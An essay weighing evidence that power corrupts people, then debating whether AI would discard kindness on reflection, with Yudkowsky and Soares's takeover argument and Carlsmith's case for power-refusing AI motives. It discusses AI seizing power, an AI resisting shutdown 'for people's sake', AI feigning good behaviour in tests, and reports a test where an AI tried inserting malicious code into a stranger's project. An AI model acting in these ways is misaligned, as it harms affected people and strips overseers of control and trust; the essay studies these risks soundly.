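The review *On power and its corrupting effects* concludes that power reduces empathy and compassion. Among other evidence, it cites studies in which people with more power felt less distress at others' pain and were worse at reading their emotions.

Some of the best-known evidence has not held up well. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, Galinsky and colleagues (2006) asked people to draw a capital E on their own forehead. Participants led to feel powerful were more likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk repeated this experiment in person and online, and reported mixed results in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (2017). Their overall odds ratio was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33). A ratio of 1 would mean that power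 made no difference, so their data are consistent with no effect or a modest effect in either direction.

Another attempt to replicate the 2006 findings, by the Many Labs 3 project, found no evidence that power affects perspective-taking, according to FORRT's atlas of replications. The atlas also lists a 2025 replication of a study of empathic concern, which tested 265 people and found no significant difference between the "powerful" and "powerless" conditions.

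Studies of helping are more relevant here than studies of drawing letters. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants. On average, a temporary feeling of power had no significant effect on helping, but the effect varied with how visible the help was to others and with the kind of appeal people received. That fits the pessimist's suspicion that reputation matters, but it is far from showing that powerful people are kind only when someone is watching.

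Many of these experiments may not have made anyone feel powerful. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* describes three preregistered studies, meaning the researchers committed to their methods and predictions in advance. In the first two, standard techniques failed to change participants' sense of power or their concern for their reputation.

Social class provides a less artificial comparison, though rich people aren't necessarily powerful. *Social class and prosociality* (2025) combined 471 studies and found that higher-class people were very slightly more helpful, with correlations of about 0.06. The review of power's corrupting effects reported the opposite tendency for compassion.

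So the experiments don't support the idea that a little power reliably makes people less kind. They provide almost no evidence about absolute power, because volunteers feel powerful for only ten minutes and still live among people who can object to what they do. The case against absolute power rests mainly on history, but ruthless people may be more likely to seize power. If so, the way dictators behave is only partly an effect of having power.

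### Would an AI edit its kindness out?

People sometimes revise their own values. Someone who enjoys sneering at a rival group may have a slight doubt, think it over and stop. Soares uses this example to show that reflection can lead people to give up the stronger of two impulses, and suspects that an AI could give up its kindness in the same way.

Suppose the agent on the server spares photographs if it finds a note about them and deletes them otherwise. Once it notices the inconsistency, it could resolve it either by checking with every owner or by no longer making exceptions for notes. Soares imagines an AI that is nice to a smiling person in front of its camera but not to distant people it can't see, and resolves the conflict by discarding the niceness. Another AI might be kind when thinking about particular people but ruthless when reasoning about game theory. It might decide that the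 game theory was right and replace its kindness with a calculation of when cooperation would benefit it.

Yudkowsky and Soares develop the argument in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, where they point out that curiosity is a rough guide to which information is worth having. An AI that had curiosity but wasn't fond of it might remove it once it could work out the value of information directly. They think kindness is at similar risk. Small differences could also decide the outcome. They know several people who trace their personal philosophy to one thought they had at the age of five, six or seven, and who doubt they would have had the same thought later.

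One commenter replied to Soares that an agent that already values altruism for its own sake, and approves of doing so, will try to avoid any change it expects to remove that value, much as the loving mother would refuse the pill. Yudkowsky and Soares's own example supports this reply. They imagine an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. When it examines this goal, it sees that having the goal leads to more giant cheesecakes, so it keeps the goal. An AI that wanted people to flourish could reason the same way.

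Human parents also give the reply some support. Many know that selection favoured their love for their children because it spread their genes. They don't respond by loving their children less, or by donating sperm or eggs to spread their genes further.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the AI is like when it starts revising itself. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI will fix whatever *it* regards as a flaw, and that if it doesn't care about human welfare, it probably doesn't care about caring either. Soares has to assume that kindness will be a habit that was useful in training and that the AI has no particular wish to keep. The reply has to assume that the AI wants people's welfare for its own sake, that this desire influences how it changes itself, and that it can foresee what the changes will do. The commenter concedes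 that it is probably hard to connect a value to the AI's reflection firmly enough for the value to last. Hinton's doubt about whether a protective instinct would survive once an AI could rewrite its own code is about the same difficulty.

### The case for doom

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect training to produce the right kind of caring to begin with. Their book's central argument runs roughly like this:

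1. AIs built with anything like current methods will have a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce highly rated behaviour in training.
2. The world that such an AI would most like to bring about is one that people would consider worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI will be able to take over and bring it about.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect such an AI to care about us even a little, and they argue in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* that most ways of caring a little would turn out badly. This answers the objection that we might still do quite well if an AI that controlled the universe spent a billionth of it on people. An AI that liked having humans around might edit us to suit its other preferences, as people who love nature might still get rid of its more agonizing parasites. If it granted every human wish, someone would soon wish for the end of humanity. If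 it counted all living things as people, it might build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that "caring about us in the right way is a narrow target".

These examples are meant as illustrations, not predictions, and listing ways an AI's care for people could go wrong doesn't establish how likely that is. The examples also all involve an AI that has already escaped human control. They are a good reason not to give total power to an AI that cares about people only roughly as it should, but they don't show that every AI with imperfect motives will take that power.

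### Safe motives that aren't human

Joe Carlsmith focuses on this gap in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), which he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic. He finds it plausible that AIs will have alien motives but thinks the book underrates what AIs learn from human text. Natural selection couldn't make people want to spread their genes, because nobody had the concept of genetic fitness until recently. But a language model learns what honesty is early in its training, so later training can build on that concept.

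Carlsmith also accepts that a world optimized to the limit for slightly wrong values would be roughly worthless. But he doesn't think anyone should build an AI to run the world. He wants AIs that follow instructions safely, and such an AI needs only to reject dangerous options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power, when they actually arise.

The motives he has in mind apply to actions more than to outcomes. An agent that is honest in this sense checks whether what it is about to say is a lie and, if so, doesn't say it. It won't lie today even to prevent itself from telling five lies next week. An agent that tried to minimize the number of lies in the world might do almost anything, including taking control of everyone who might tell one.

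Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour throughout training. The second AI will do something odd in some situation. But two honest people also have slightly different ideas of what counts as a lie, and they agree in nearly every case that comes up. The second AI is safe if its concept matches ours in the dangerous cases it actually encounters.

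Carlsmith thinks that refusing to seize power is more like recognizing a cat, and that optimizing the whole future is more like creating the most cat-like image possible. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, so they must recognize cats in some inhuman way, yet they work well on most new photographs. Creating the most cat-like image is much more demanding, because the search will exploit any difference between how the classifier and people identify cats. Carlsmith knows of arguments that slightly wrong values lead to disaster under extreme optimization, but of no comparable argument that a slightly wrong disposition to refuse power does.

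Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligent AI would constantly be in situations unlike its training because it would have so many more options. Carlsmith replies that developers could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, then test it thoroughly at its new level of ability before giving it any such options. This would fail if the AI behaved well in tests just to mislead the developers, which he regards as a serious danger.

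The earlier formula can also describe the choice to go rogue, if *g* is what the AI would gain by seizing power, *pL* its expected loss from a failed attempt, and *h* its aversion to the act itself. Yudkowsky and Soares picture an AI so dominant that *p* is close to zero and *g* is enormous. Carlsmith hopes to keep *p* high, at least for AIs of intermediate ability, by restricting their options, so that a moderate *h* is enough to deter them. He doesn't recommend making *h* infinite, because an AI with an absolute aversion to breaking a rule might be too cautious to be useful.

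Byrnes also admits that an AI with a long-term goal may look for a way to reach it that its scruples don't rule out. In his example, an AI wants everyone to be blissful but also wants to respect social norms. It might get its way by gradually shifting the norms, perhaps without intending to. His optimist replies that an AI that cared about norms would notice the pattern and object to it.

One advantage of Carlsmith's standard is that an AI can visibly fail it. During a test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. This was far from a takeover, and the AI was pursuing an assigned task rather than some alien goal, but it had a real opportunity to do harm and behaved unsafely by taking it.

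### Does this standard ask for altruism?

An AI could meet Carlsmith's standard without caring about anyone, provided it refused to lie, resist shutdown or seize power. He calls motives "human-like" if they are built from human concepts, whether or not any human has them. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have human-like motives if it meant the same thing by "paperclip" as we do.

Such an AI might still delete the photographs. It was told to free space on the server, and deleting them breaks no law and gives it no power. It would also be only about as kind as the people instructing it, apart from whatever it refused to do for anyone.

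Altruism could even make the standard harder to meet. Carlsmith argues that an AI with perfect long-term values would also have a reason to take over, since it could do more good by taking charge than by leaving decisions to humans, who quarrel and are often mistaken. An AI that cared deeply about people might resist shutdown for their sake. Carlsmith therefore wants an AI to refuse to seize power even when it believes that doing so would help people.

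Relying on strange, poorly understood drives to keep a smarter-than-human AI obedient seems extremely dangerous to him, even if it might work. He hopes AIs of intermediate ability will be safe enough to help researchers find something better before anyone has to rely on such drives.
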